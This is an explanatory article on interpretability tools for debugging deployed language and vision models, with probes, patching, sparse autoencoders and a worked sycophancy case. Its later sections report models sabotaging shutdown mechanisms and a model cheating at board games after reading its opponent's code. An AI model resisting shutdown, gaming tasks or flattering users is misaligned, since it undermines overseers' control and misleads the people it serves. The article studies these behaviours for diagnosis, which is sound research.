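# Using interpretability tools to debug deployed language and vision models

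## What debugging a trained model involves

Debugging a trained model means finding out why a neural network does something its developers did not intend, then changing the network, its training or the software around it until the behaviour stops. Language models, which continue text, and vision-language models, which also take in images, now run inside products that millions of people use. Developers usually learn about these models' faults from complaints. A complaint describes an output, which often has several possible explanations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have therefore built methods for examining how a model produces its output.

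A bug in a trained model is a repeatable gap between what the model should do and what it does. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, gives a similar definition but also uses "bug" for the imperfection that causes the gap. The distinction matters because a developer can be sure that a bug exists without knowing its cause. *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models* (Beekman, 2026) uses medical terms to make a similar distinction. A symptom is a bad output that anyone can see, while a sign is evidence that usually takes an instrument to find.

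A bug has to be repeatable because language models choose their words partly at random, so a single odd reply may be chance. A bug shows up as a rate of bad replies over many inputs, and that rate can be low. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. Engineers had trouble telling the early complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

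When an ordinary program miscalculates a bill, a programmer can find the line responsible, pause the program there, inspect the variables and correct the line. A trained model has no such line. Beekman points out that the code that runs a model can be correct while the model misbehaves, because the behaviour comes from billions of weights, which are numbers set during training rather than written by a programmer. Developers therefore fix a model by retraining it on more data instead of editing source code, according to *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (2023).

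### Tokens, layers and training

Before a language model processes a sentence, a small program splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. The model works on these lists and ends by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Software converts the scores into probabilities, usually discards the least likely tokens, and picks the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities. It then appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

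Images go through a similar step. The software cuts the picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. To measure what a model gets from a picture, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, shuffle the patches, which keeps the image's overall statistics but destroys its layout, and record how much worse the model then predicts the accompanying text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) examines a popular design in which a vision encoder, a network specialised for images, processes the picture first. A small translation block then converts the result into a form that an existing language model can take in. Some newer models, such as Gemma 4 12B, have no vision encoder.

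The model itself is a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that turns up in many interpretability experiments, has 32. For every token, every layer produces an activation: a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in this model, that holds what the network has worked out so far at that position. Within a layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's list separately. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads in all. None of these parts overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream:

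$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation that enters layer $\ell$ at some token, $a_\ell$ is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and $m_\ell$ is the output of its feed-forward block. After the last layer, the model computes the logits from the accumulated sum. An investigator can therefore identify what one head contributed to the sum, remove that contribution, or add something new.

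A feature is a property that the model represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations. Activations represent different features at different depths. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study CLIP, a vision encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds an activation from a few active units. CLIP's early layers mostly represented colours and simple patterns, its middle layers objects, and its late layers whole scenes.

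Training sets the weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a large body of text, and training adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as ideal replies to customers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a reward signal scores them, and the update makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's score combines many signals, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. All these stages change the same weights, which contain no record of which stage made which change.

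### Where a cause can lie

A bug can originate in the prompt, the surrounding software, the training data, or the reward. It can also be in what the model represents or in how those representations affect the output.

Faults in the prompt or the software don't change the model's weights. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic, traces the complaints to three changes, none of them in a model's weights. One change added a line limiting the length of replies to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from it. Engineers found the effect by deleting lines from the prompt and rerunning a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Another change was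 a software bug that could be fixed by correcting the code. A routine meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after an idle hour, kept clearing it on every later turn, which made the assistant seem forgetful.

A data fault is bad behaviour caused by what the training data contain, omit or correlate. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately created one. They placed every bird against a background of sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs. When they gave it pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals, it labelled them "bird" or "dog" according to the background 97% of the time.

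Small faults in the reward can go unnoticed for months. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality tended to score replies containing those words above replies without them. The habit spread to conversations without the personality, and replies full of creatures appeared in the fine-tuning data for a later model, so by then the fault was probably in the data as well as the reward. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the data. One model had begun training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its prompt.

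In a representation fault, the model does not encode a distinction it needs, or merges it with another. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched for such faults in CLIP by collecting pairs of images that CLIP encodes almost identically (a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction) but that another vision model, DINOv2, encodes quite differently (below 0.6). A benchmark made of such pairs covers nine kinds of detail that CLIP often misreads, which *un²CLIP* (2025) lists. They include orientation, counting, viewpoint and printed text. A language model that receives its images through CLIP may therefore have little information about which way a dog is facing, though the small differences between CLIP's encodings may still provide some.

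In a readout fault, the information is present in the model but the output does not use it. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) tested six vision-language models on altered images. A simple classifier could usually separate altered images from originals using only the output of each model's vision encoder, yet the model's top answer token changed on just 2% to 11% of the same samples. The same language models responded to visual changes on other samples, so the problem is more likely a failure to pass the information along than an inability to use it.

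The same bug can belong to more than one of these five places, because prompt, data and reward describe where a bug comes from, while representation and readout describe how it works inside the model. The bird classifier's fault has to be described both ways. Its training pictures caused the fault, but the 97% figure doesn't show whether the network never encoded the shape of a bird or encoded it and relied on the sky anyway.

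### Four operations on activations

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares studying a model's outputs to debugging with print statements, where each experiment adds a little information to a picture that may be misleading. It compares mechanistic understanding to using a real debugger. The debugger comparison is partly a hope, since investigators currently have only a handful of basic operations. They have tried all of them on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's stated beliefs even when those beliefs are false.

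A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. The investigator collects activations from inputs for which the property is already known, fits a weighted sum of the activations that separates the cases, and tests it on inputs not used in the fitting. The classifier in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* was a probe. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied probes to Llama-3.1-8B as it answered four-choice science questions. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own but incorrectly after the user added a remark such as "I believe the answer is (B)". In a few attention heads, in layers before the model settles on an answer, the probes could read the user's wrong answer well and the correct answer poorly. A successful probe shows that information is present, but the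 model may not use it, as happened with the vision models that did not use the information from their own encoders.

Ablation removes a component's contribution and runs the model again, much as one might delete lines from a system prompt to see what changes. When Chen and colleagues ablated a small set of those early heads, most of the agreement with false opinions disappeared, and accuracy on the plain questions barely changed. In two other models, the signal was spread over more heads. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ablated heads in Gemma-2-2B and found that agreement with false claims rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts went from 69% to 70%. The results are compatible if the heads that Chen and colleagues found carry what the user believes and Pandey's carry a signal that the statement is wrong. Chen and colleagues interpret the earlier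 work in roughly this way.

Ablation can make a component seem more or less important than it is. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, setting a component's output to zero can produce activations that never occur in the model's normal use, so some of the damage may be an artefact. Removing a component that matters can also have no effect. In a model with 70 billion weights, replacing the heads' output with its average no longer had the effect it had in smaller models, although other interventions on the same heads still did. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, meaning that other parts of a large model can do the same job.

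Steering adds a direction $v$ to the activations while the model runs, replacing $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the trait $v$ represents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, such as sycophancy, that developers can extract automatically from a written description of the trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested directions for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of them reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-made direction on one model and 98% as much on another, though the strength needed tuning for each task. Such a reduction is little evidence of what caused the sycophancy, because a push towards scepticism may reduce agreement whatever the cause.

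Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. It needs two prompts that differ only in the respect under study. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) separates two directions of copying. Moving activations from a run that goes well into one that goes badly shows which of them suffice to restore the good behaviour, and moving them the other way shows which ones the good behaviour depends on. Chen and colleagues did the former. At each layer in turn, they took the residual stream at the last token of the plain prompt and put it into the run with the user's wrong opinion. They then computed the share of the shift that the patch had undone:

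$$\bar\Delta(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of the model's original, correct answer minus the logit of the answer the user suggested. A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 that it fully restored the original answer. The curve began to rise around layer 12.

That number is ambiguous on its own, because layer 12 might be where the model starts choosing any answer at all. So Chen and colleagues ran a control prompt that contained no opinion, and swapped the letters of two options so that the correct letter changed. Patching had almost no effect on this prompt before layer 17. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token about five layers before the model retrieves an answer, and biases the retrieval. Mostly the same heads were responsible across several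 phrasings of a stated opinion, with eight of the top ten in common each time. When the user named no answer and only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to four of ten, and some of the new heads seemed to suppress the model's own correct answer. The same model therefore had two fairly separate mechanisms for giving in to the user. The models tested had 7 to 9 billion weights and were answering factual questions, so the details may not carry over to larger models.

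### A customer-service model after an update

In a hypothetical case, a retailer runs a customer-service model that used to correct people who misremembered the returns policy, which allows 30 days for opened headphones. After an update, a customer writes that the limit is 60 days, and the model agrees and offers to start the return. It also agrees with mistaken claims about warranties and delivery charges. When someone asks what the limit is without making a claim, the model still answers 30 days.

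The update included three changes, any of which could have caused the complaints. The retailer's engineers added a line to the system prompt asking for warmth. They ran a round of reinforcement learning that used customers' thumbs-up ratings as part of the reward. They also fine-tuned the model on new support transcripts, excluding every conversation that involved a dispute.

The prompt line may well be the cause. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer but keep the same content. When users stated a false belief, the warm models made errors 11 percentage points more often than the originals. In two of the models, a system prompt asking for warmth had a similar but less consistent effect, raising errors by up to 12 and 14 points when users stated false beliefs.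 Most of the fine-tuned models scored about the same as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the retailer's routine checks might well have missed the problem too. If the prompt line is the cause, the retailer can fix the problem by deleting or rewording it, without further training.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. If the same thing happened to the retailer's model, it might still register that "60 days" is wrong but agree because agreement earned higher ratings. This would be a readout fault, and Pandey calls the pattern "registered-but-overridden". More training text about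 the returns policy would not help, because the model would already have learned the policy. The engineers would need to change the reward and train the model again.

The transcripts may instead have taught the model to treat whatever a customer asserts as true, because with every dispute gone, almost no customer in the training data was wrong about the policy. The model would then register no conflict between a customer's claim and the policy, even though it can recite the policy when asked. Pandey calls this "blind agreement". It is a fault in the model's representations, caused by a fault in the data. The repair is to restore conversations in which a customer is mistaken and the agent says so. Penalising agreement in the reward would be a poor substitute, because a model that cannot tell true claims from false ones might learn to contradict everybody.

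All three accounts predict the same conversations, including the correct answer when nobody makes a claim. Rerunning the complaints without the prompt line is easy and would largely settle whether the line is at fault. The ratings and the transcripts are harder to separate because they differ in what happens inside the model before it agrees, though some tests look for that difference. Published evidence leans towards overriding, in which the model registers that a claim is wrong but agrees anyway. Across twelve open models, Pandey found that the heads most active in judging isolated false statements were largely the same ones that responded to a user's false claim. However, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that with a user's wrong opinion in the prompt, models did not form a strong preference for the correct answer at any layer. A model could register that a claim is wrong without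 strongly favouring the right answer. These experiments concern general knowledge, and the results may not hold for a retailer's policy learned from a narrow set of transcripts.

OpenAI acted before it had a full diagnosis. It edited the system prompt late on the Sunday after the release and began rolling back the whole update on the Monday, which took about 24 hours. The retailer could do the same. A rollback would fix the bug whichever of the three explanations is right, because it would remove the prompt line, the ratings and the transcripts together. But it would also remove the improvements the update was meant to make, and the bug would return as soon as the engineers restored the change that caused it.

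## Finding causes from outputs alone

Output-based diagnosis infers the cause of a bug from a model's inputs and outputs, without examining its activations. The outputs include any reasoning the model writes before its answer. A company that trained the model can also search its training data and the reward scores of past replies, while outsiders usually have only the conversations. In *Generative AI Archaeology*, Elliott compares people who study finished models to archaeologists. Some of their discoveries come from luck, when somebody notices odd behaviour in a public model, and others come from exploiting the mathematics of how models work.

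An investigator collects failures, groups them by kind of input, and forms a hypothesis about what those inputs have in common. The investigator then edits one element of the prompt and measures how much the failure rate changes. This routine dates back to at least 2020, when Wexler and Tenney, in *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, described a Google program that combined grouping, edited inputs and side-by-side comparison of two models.

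### Grouping the failures

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) distinguishes a failure case, one input that the model gets wrong, from a failure mode, a recurring pattern of failures with a common cause. For example, wrongly telling one customer that headphones can be returned after 60 days is a failure case, while agreeing with false claims about shop policy is a failure mode.

Slice discovery is the automatic search for such patterns. A slice is a group of inputs that share some recognisable property, and the search looks for slices on which the model does worse than elsewhere. *Domino* (2022) gives a formal condition for a slice $S$ and a performance score $\ell$, such as accuracy:

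$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S = 1] < \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid S = 0] - \epsilon$$

The average score inside the slice must be lower than the average outside it by more than $\epsilon$, a margin that depends on the application.

Most algorithms turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together, and then look for clusters with many errors. Embedding the question alone tends to group failures by topic, so different mistakes about the same topic are mixed together. Huang and colleagues therefore add a description of the error before computing the embedding. To name a cluster, they show a language model a few typical failures from the cluster's centre and a few from its edge. They pair each failure from the edge with the most similar question that the model under test answered correctly, which helps show where the pattern stops.

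A slice can be a real failure pattern and still account for few of a model's errors. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) measured two properties of a slice. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall inside it, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers inside it divided by the number of right ones. They sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one required and looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning at least one answer in three was wrong. GPT-4o had one such skill, which covered 11.2% of its errors. The older GPT-3.5-turbo had five, which covered 37.6%. Automatic methods had mixed success at rediscovering these patterns.

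People also misread slices. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues asked 15 computer science students to look at groups of photographs on which an object detector did badly and describe where it failed. They then gathered new photographs matching each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its usual level. Of the descriptions they could check, 73% were correct for groups found by the algorithm Domino, 49% for groups found by another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and 35% for groups of random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Three students saw each slice, and for three-quarters of the slices from the two algorithms, they did not all give the same description.

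The number of photographs in a slice that fitted its description did not predict whether the description was correct. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is because the algorithms pick out errors, so a slice of broccoli on pizza may contain the few such pictures that the detector missed and leave out the many that it got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) makes the same point and proposes collecting all the examples that fit a description before believing it. Somebody has to decide which examples fit, but they don't have to label every one. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Wald and colleagues reached competitive accuracy on several slices of toxic comments with 2% to 10% of the labels by asking the annotator about the most uncertain cases.

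### Comparing two models with BehaviorBox

Slice discovery depends on knowing which outputs are wrong, but ordinary writing rarely has one right next word. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing two models. It finds kinds of context in which one model predicts existing text better than the other, which is useful to a developer who wants to know what an update changed.

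Both models process the same documents, about 80 million words of web pages, code, books and articles, and the software records the probability that each assigns to every word. A third model, Longformer, supplies an embedding of 768 numbers for each word in its context. Joining the three gives a list of 770 numbers:

$$x_w = [\,e_w,\; p_{w,1},\; p_{w,2}\,]$$

where $e_w$ is the embedding of word $w$, and $p_{w,1}$ and $p_{w,2}$ are the two models' probabilities for it. Tjuatja and Neubig train a sparse autoencoder on these lists, with 3,000 latents of which about 50 are active for a typical word. They scale up the two probabilities to make up 70% of each list's magnitude, since otherwise the autoencoder could ignore them. It never receives the activations of the two models under comparison, so the method still works from outputs, though it needs access to their probabilities.

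For each latent, the software collects a group of up to 50 words that activate it most. The software keeps the group if the median gap between the two models' probabilities exceeds 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than about 2.7 times the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes a label for the group and checks it in a second pass. Tjuatja and Neubig corrected some labels by hand and threw out groups that made no sense.

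BehaviorBox compared Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Researchers usually summarize such comparisons with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The chat version of the smaller Llama had a much worse perplexity than the original, 13.9 against 9.9, yet it predicted better in 17 of the 26 groups BehaviorBox found. Chat versions tended to do better on conversational phrases. Comparisons between Llama and OLMo models of equal size produced the most groups, even though the models had almost the same perplexity. Llama was better at predicting quotation marks and runs of tabs, and OLMo was better at commas and semicolons.

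To test whether the differences also appear when the models write their own text rather than predict other people's, Tjuatja and Neubig had the two larger base models write 500 texts each with no prompt. They counted eight strings that they expected, based on the groups, one model to use more. Six of the differences were statistically significant, but three of those had p-values of 0.02 or 0.03 and would not be significant after a strict correction for running eight tests. The method is a reasonable source of hypotheses about where two models differ, but a group label such as "quotation marks" doesn't explain why they differ.

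### A prompt-edit experiment

Editing the prompt can directly test a hypothesis about it. Suppose the retailer's engineers suspect the line asking for warmth. They write 400 customer messages, each containing a false claim about policy, and run each message through the updated model with and without the line. The counts that follow are invented.

With the line, the model agrees with 248 of the false claims (62%). Without it, the model agrees with 212 (53%). Because both runs use the same messages, the engineers can count the messages on which the two runs differ. On $b = 60$ of the $n = 400$ messages the model agrees only when the line is present, and on $c = 24$ only when it is absent. The estimated effect and its standard error are

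$$d = \frac{b - c}{n} = 0.09, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{\,b + c - (b-c)^2/n\,}}{n} \approx 0.022$$

The 95% interval is $d \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}$, or roughly 5 to 13 percentage points. The whole interval is well above zero, so the line increases agreement on messages like these.

The engineers should also run a control, because any change to a prompt can shift a model's behaviour. When they replace the warmth line with one of equal length about metric units, the model agrees with 214 claims, close to the 212 it agreed with when the line was missing. So the change in behaviour comes from the request for warmth rather than from having an extra line in the prompt.

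With the old prompt, the model from before the update agrees with 20 of the 400 claims (5%), so deleting the line removes only 9 points of a 57-point rise. If nothing else in the software changed, the other 48 points come from the new weights. The experiment cannot show how many of those points come from the customers' ratings and how many from the support transcripts, since both changed the same weights.

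The edit shows that, for this model and this kind of message, a particular element of the input changes the failure rate by a measured amount. It doesn't identify which computation inside the model produces the change, or which training examples gave rise to that computation. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a set of investigations into odd behaviour by language models, calls edits to the prompt or environment "by far our most effective method" for checking a hypothesis, but adds that an investigator may not know what an edit has really changed. For example, a request for warmth might make the model value agreement more, or make it less inclined to check the claim at all.

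### Apparent resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and reported in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This behaviour might come from a drive for self-preservation or from conflicting instructions. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), an interpretability team at Google DeepMind investigated the cause using only transcripts and prompt edits.

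In the team's version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro runs a command to fetch maths problems one by one. The third problem comes with a notice that the next request will shut the machine down, before the model has submitted its answers. The team counted the model as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately. This is stricter than Palisade's measure, which counted only successful sabotage.

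| What the model was up against | Compliance in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Clarified instruction: shutdown takes precedence | 100% |
| Clarified instruction, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown notice arrives only after the answers are in | 100% |

Whenever the model had the advance instruction and still did not comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the maths task or saving its progress. This suggested that a conflict between two orders was to blame. Clarifying the instruction tested that hypothesis, as did moving the shutdown to after the task. The same clarified wording produced full compliance from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in more than 500 episodes.

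No failures in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The clarified instruction also told the model to keep requesting problems, in addition to giving shutdown priority. The team had noticed that the model sometimes stopped without issuing any command, apparently treating this as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clearer directions about what to type.

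Palisade's own prompts better isolate the effect of instruction priority. The two strongest versions in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* are identical except for a final sentence that puts shutdown above every other instruction. Palisade found that clearer wording reduced resistance but did not always eliminate it. In Google DeepMind's environment, Palisade's clarified prompts also worked less well than Google DeepMind's own. According to Palisade's figures, collected in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), xAI's Grok 4 resisted 72% of the time when asked to allow shutdown, 67% when told to allow it even if that interrupted the task, and 2% when told that shutdown took priority over everything else. These results fit well with a conflict between instructions, but they also show that a few words can greatly change a model's behavior.

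A reader commenting on the Google DeepMind study interpreted the same numbers differently, suggesting that the model may work out that staying on is useful for almost any goal, but that an explicit order outweighs this reasoning. If so, developers could correct each bad behaviour with an instruction and still leave the tendency in place. A member of the team replied that the goal of finishing one particular task explains everything observed, so there is no need to assume a general drive. Both explanations predict full compliance with a clear order, and the edits cannot distinguish between them. The study concludes only that this environment is poor evidence for self-preservation, and does not rule it out.

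A model's written reasoning cannot establish the cause either, since it may not reflect what drives the behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that an Anthropic model often justified attacks on real people by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that they were simulated.

An investigator can go a little further by varying the model's own earlier actions. In *Principled interpretability of reward hacking*, Gerson and Aditya studied models that cheat at board games against a computer, using only the access that ordinary customers have. They took a recorded game, restarted it 20 times from just before a chosen action and 20 times from just after it, and compared how often the model went on to cheat. In the games they tested, OpenAI's o3 cheated more after it had tried to read its opponent's source code, even though the attempt returned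 only an error message. They say this identifies a step in the sequence that leads to cheating but does not prove anything about the model's motives. They also found that models cheated more after trying and failing at a hard game, while a prompt that merely called the game hard did not always have that effect, so an investigator who tested only the prompt might have wrongly concluded that difficulty was irrelevant.

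### Causes in the reward

OpenAI traced why its models mentioned goblins so often without examining activations, but it relied on training records that outsiders don't have. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 came out. A few months later, OpenAI found a useful clue by grouping conversations by the personality users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times the rate per reply in the rest of the traffic. If the models had picked up the habit from a trend on the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

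That slice pointed to the personality but didn't show how it caused the habit, because the personality's prompt told the model to use playful language, and that alone might have been enough. OpenAI found the link by auditing the reward, comparing replies to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. To check whether the habit had spread to ordinary conversations, the company tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

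The evidence confirming the cause is weaker than the investigation that identified it. Mentions fell in one model after OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, which shows that the personality was producing many of them but is little evidence about the reward. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality and still mentioned goblins more than its predecessor, as one would expect if the habit was by then in the weights. The direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the suspect reward and one without, but OpenAI reported no such comparison. The reward is still the most likely origin, because OpenAI compared matched replies and found that the reward favored those that mentioned creatures.

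The trouble with the sycophantic GPT-4o update began at the stage of collecting failures, because OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation results and user data and released the update.

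OpenAI reviewed the contents of the update afterwards and concluded that several changes had combined to cause the problem. The candidates included the reward based on users' ratings, fresher data, and changes to how the model used memory. Each had looked beneficial on its own. The rollback confirmed only that something in the update was responsible. Separating the effects of three changes that may interact could take as many as eight trained models, one for each combination, and OpenAI did not report training them.

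## What a feature is and when it can be trusted

The retailer's engineers could not tell from transcripts or prompt edits whether their model represents "60 days" as wrong before agreeing with it. Suppose they look inside the model and find one unit, or latent, of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that is active when customers misstate the returns policy and inactive when customers state it correctly. They might report that the model has a feature for false policy claims. They would then be making four claims at once, because researchers use "feature" for a property in the world, a direction in activation space, a latent, and the label someone has given the latent.

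Here the property is that a customer's claim contradicts the policy. The direction is the way activations shift when that property is present. The latent is one unit of the SAE's learned dictionary, and the label is a phrase such as "false claims about shop policy". Even if the property is well defined, the direction can fail to track it. Likewise, the latent can fail to match a correct direction, and the label can misdescribe a correct latent.

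An important property can have no direction in the model. CLIP, for example, may have no usable direction for which way a dog is facing. Models also store some properties in other shapes, such as a ring for the days of the week. And one direction can affect several unrelated behaviours. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours, each at a different steering strength. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered well for one task but, when added together, steered for an unrelated third. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so they may be unlike the directions a model normally uses. Hewitt replies that critics would need a definition of "natural" directions that excludes them. Either way, successful steering is weak evidence of what a direction represents.

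A direction can exist without a matching latent, because the dictionary may miss it or split it among several latents. Even a good latent can be mislabeled. The engineers might label the latent for false claims "headphones" if all the false claims in their sample happened to concern headphones.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

SAEs rest on the assumption that an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers is a sum of a few feature directions from a much larger stock:

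$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j, \qquad m \gg n$$

where $f_j$ are the directions and most of the strengths $a_j$ are zero on any given input. The SAE tries to learn both. Its encoder turns $x$ into a list $z$ of latent activations, and its decoder rebuilds $x$ from them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}}$$

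ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1\right]$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the sparsity penalty, is $\lambda$ times the sum of the latent activations. $\lambda$ sets how much error is acceptable in return for a shorter description. For Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents.

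An invented example with two numbers and three latents is small enough to work by hand. Let the decoder bias be zero, and let

$$x = \begin{pmatrix}4\\4\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{\text{enc}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.75\\ -1.5 & 1\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix},\quad b^{\text{enc}} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\-0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{\text{dec}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 0.6\\ 0 & 1 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The encoder's scores are $4 - 3 = 1$ for latent 1, $-6 + 4 = -2$ for latent 2, and $2.4 + 3.2 - 0.6 = 5$ for latent 3. ReLU sets the negative score to zero, so $z = (1, 0, 5)$. The decoder adds one unit of $(1, 0)$ to five units of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and gets $(4, 4)$, which is exactly the original input.

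But $z = (4, 4, 0)$ also rebuilds $(4, 4)$ exactly, and it also uses two latents. The two descriptions can be ranked only by the penalty, which is $6\lambda$ for the first and $8\lambda$ for the second.

A TopK SAE drops the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores, setting the rest to zero. With $k = 2$, the training objective does not favour $(1, 0, 5)$ over $(4, 4, 0)$, so training could settle on either. With $k = 1$, only latent 3 stays active and the reconstruction is $(3, 4)$. Latent 1 is now inactive because latent 3 outranks it, even though latent 1's score has not changed. Two common variants set the cutoff differently. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

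### Labelling latents

Training doesn't name the latents, so investigators usually have a language model name each one from the text that activates it most. Korznikov and colleagues used a common method, collecting up to 15 passages on which a latent was most active and asking GPT-4o-mini for a short description. They then gave a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini the description and 100 new passages, 50 that activated the latent at various strengths and 50 random ones that did not. The latent's score was the share of passages the second copy classified correctly.

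Random passages make this test easy to pass. The label "headphones" would score well for a latent that tracks only false claims about headphones, because hardly any random passage mentions headphones. Correct claims about headphones would expose the mistake, but a random sample almost never includes any.

A label drawn from inputs can also miss what a unit contributes to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, written from the text that activates it, does not mention John. This example is a neuron rather than an SAE latent, but SAE latents are labelled in much the same way.

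### Neurons or a learned dictionary

The feed-forward block in each layer computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called neurons. The block multiplies each neuron's value by a fixed vector specific to that neuron and adds the result to the residual stream. Every model already has neurons, so they are the obvious unit to study. Researchers moved away from them because many looked polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

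The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ perpendicular directions, but when $n$ is large it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few features are present at a time, they seldom interfere. A network that represents features this way will have neurons that respond to unrelated concepts, and an investigator will need something like an SAE to separate them.

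Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways neurons can become polysemantic. In one, the features are at right angles but don't line up with the neurons. For example, if two features lie along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons.

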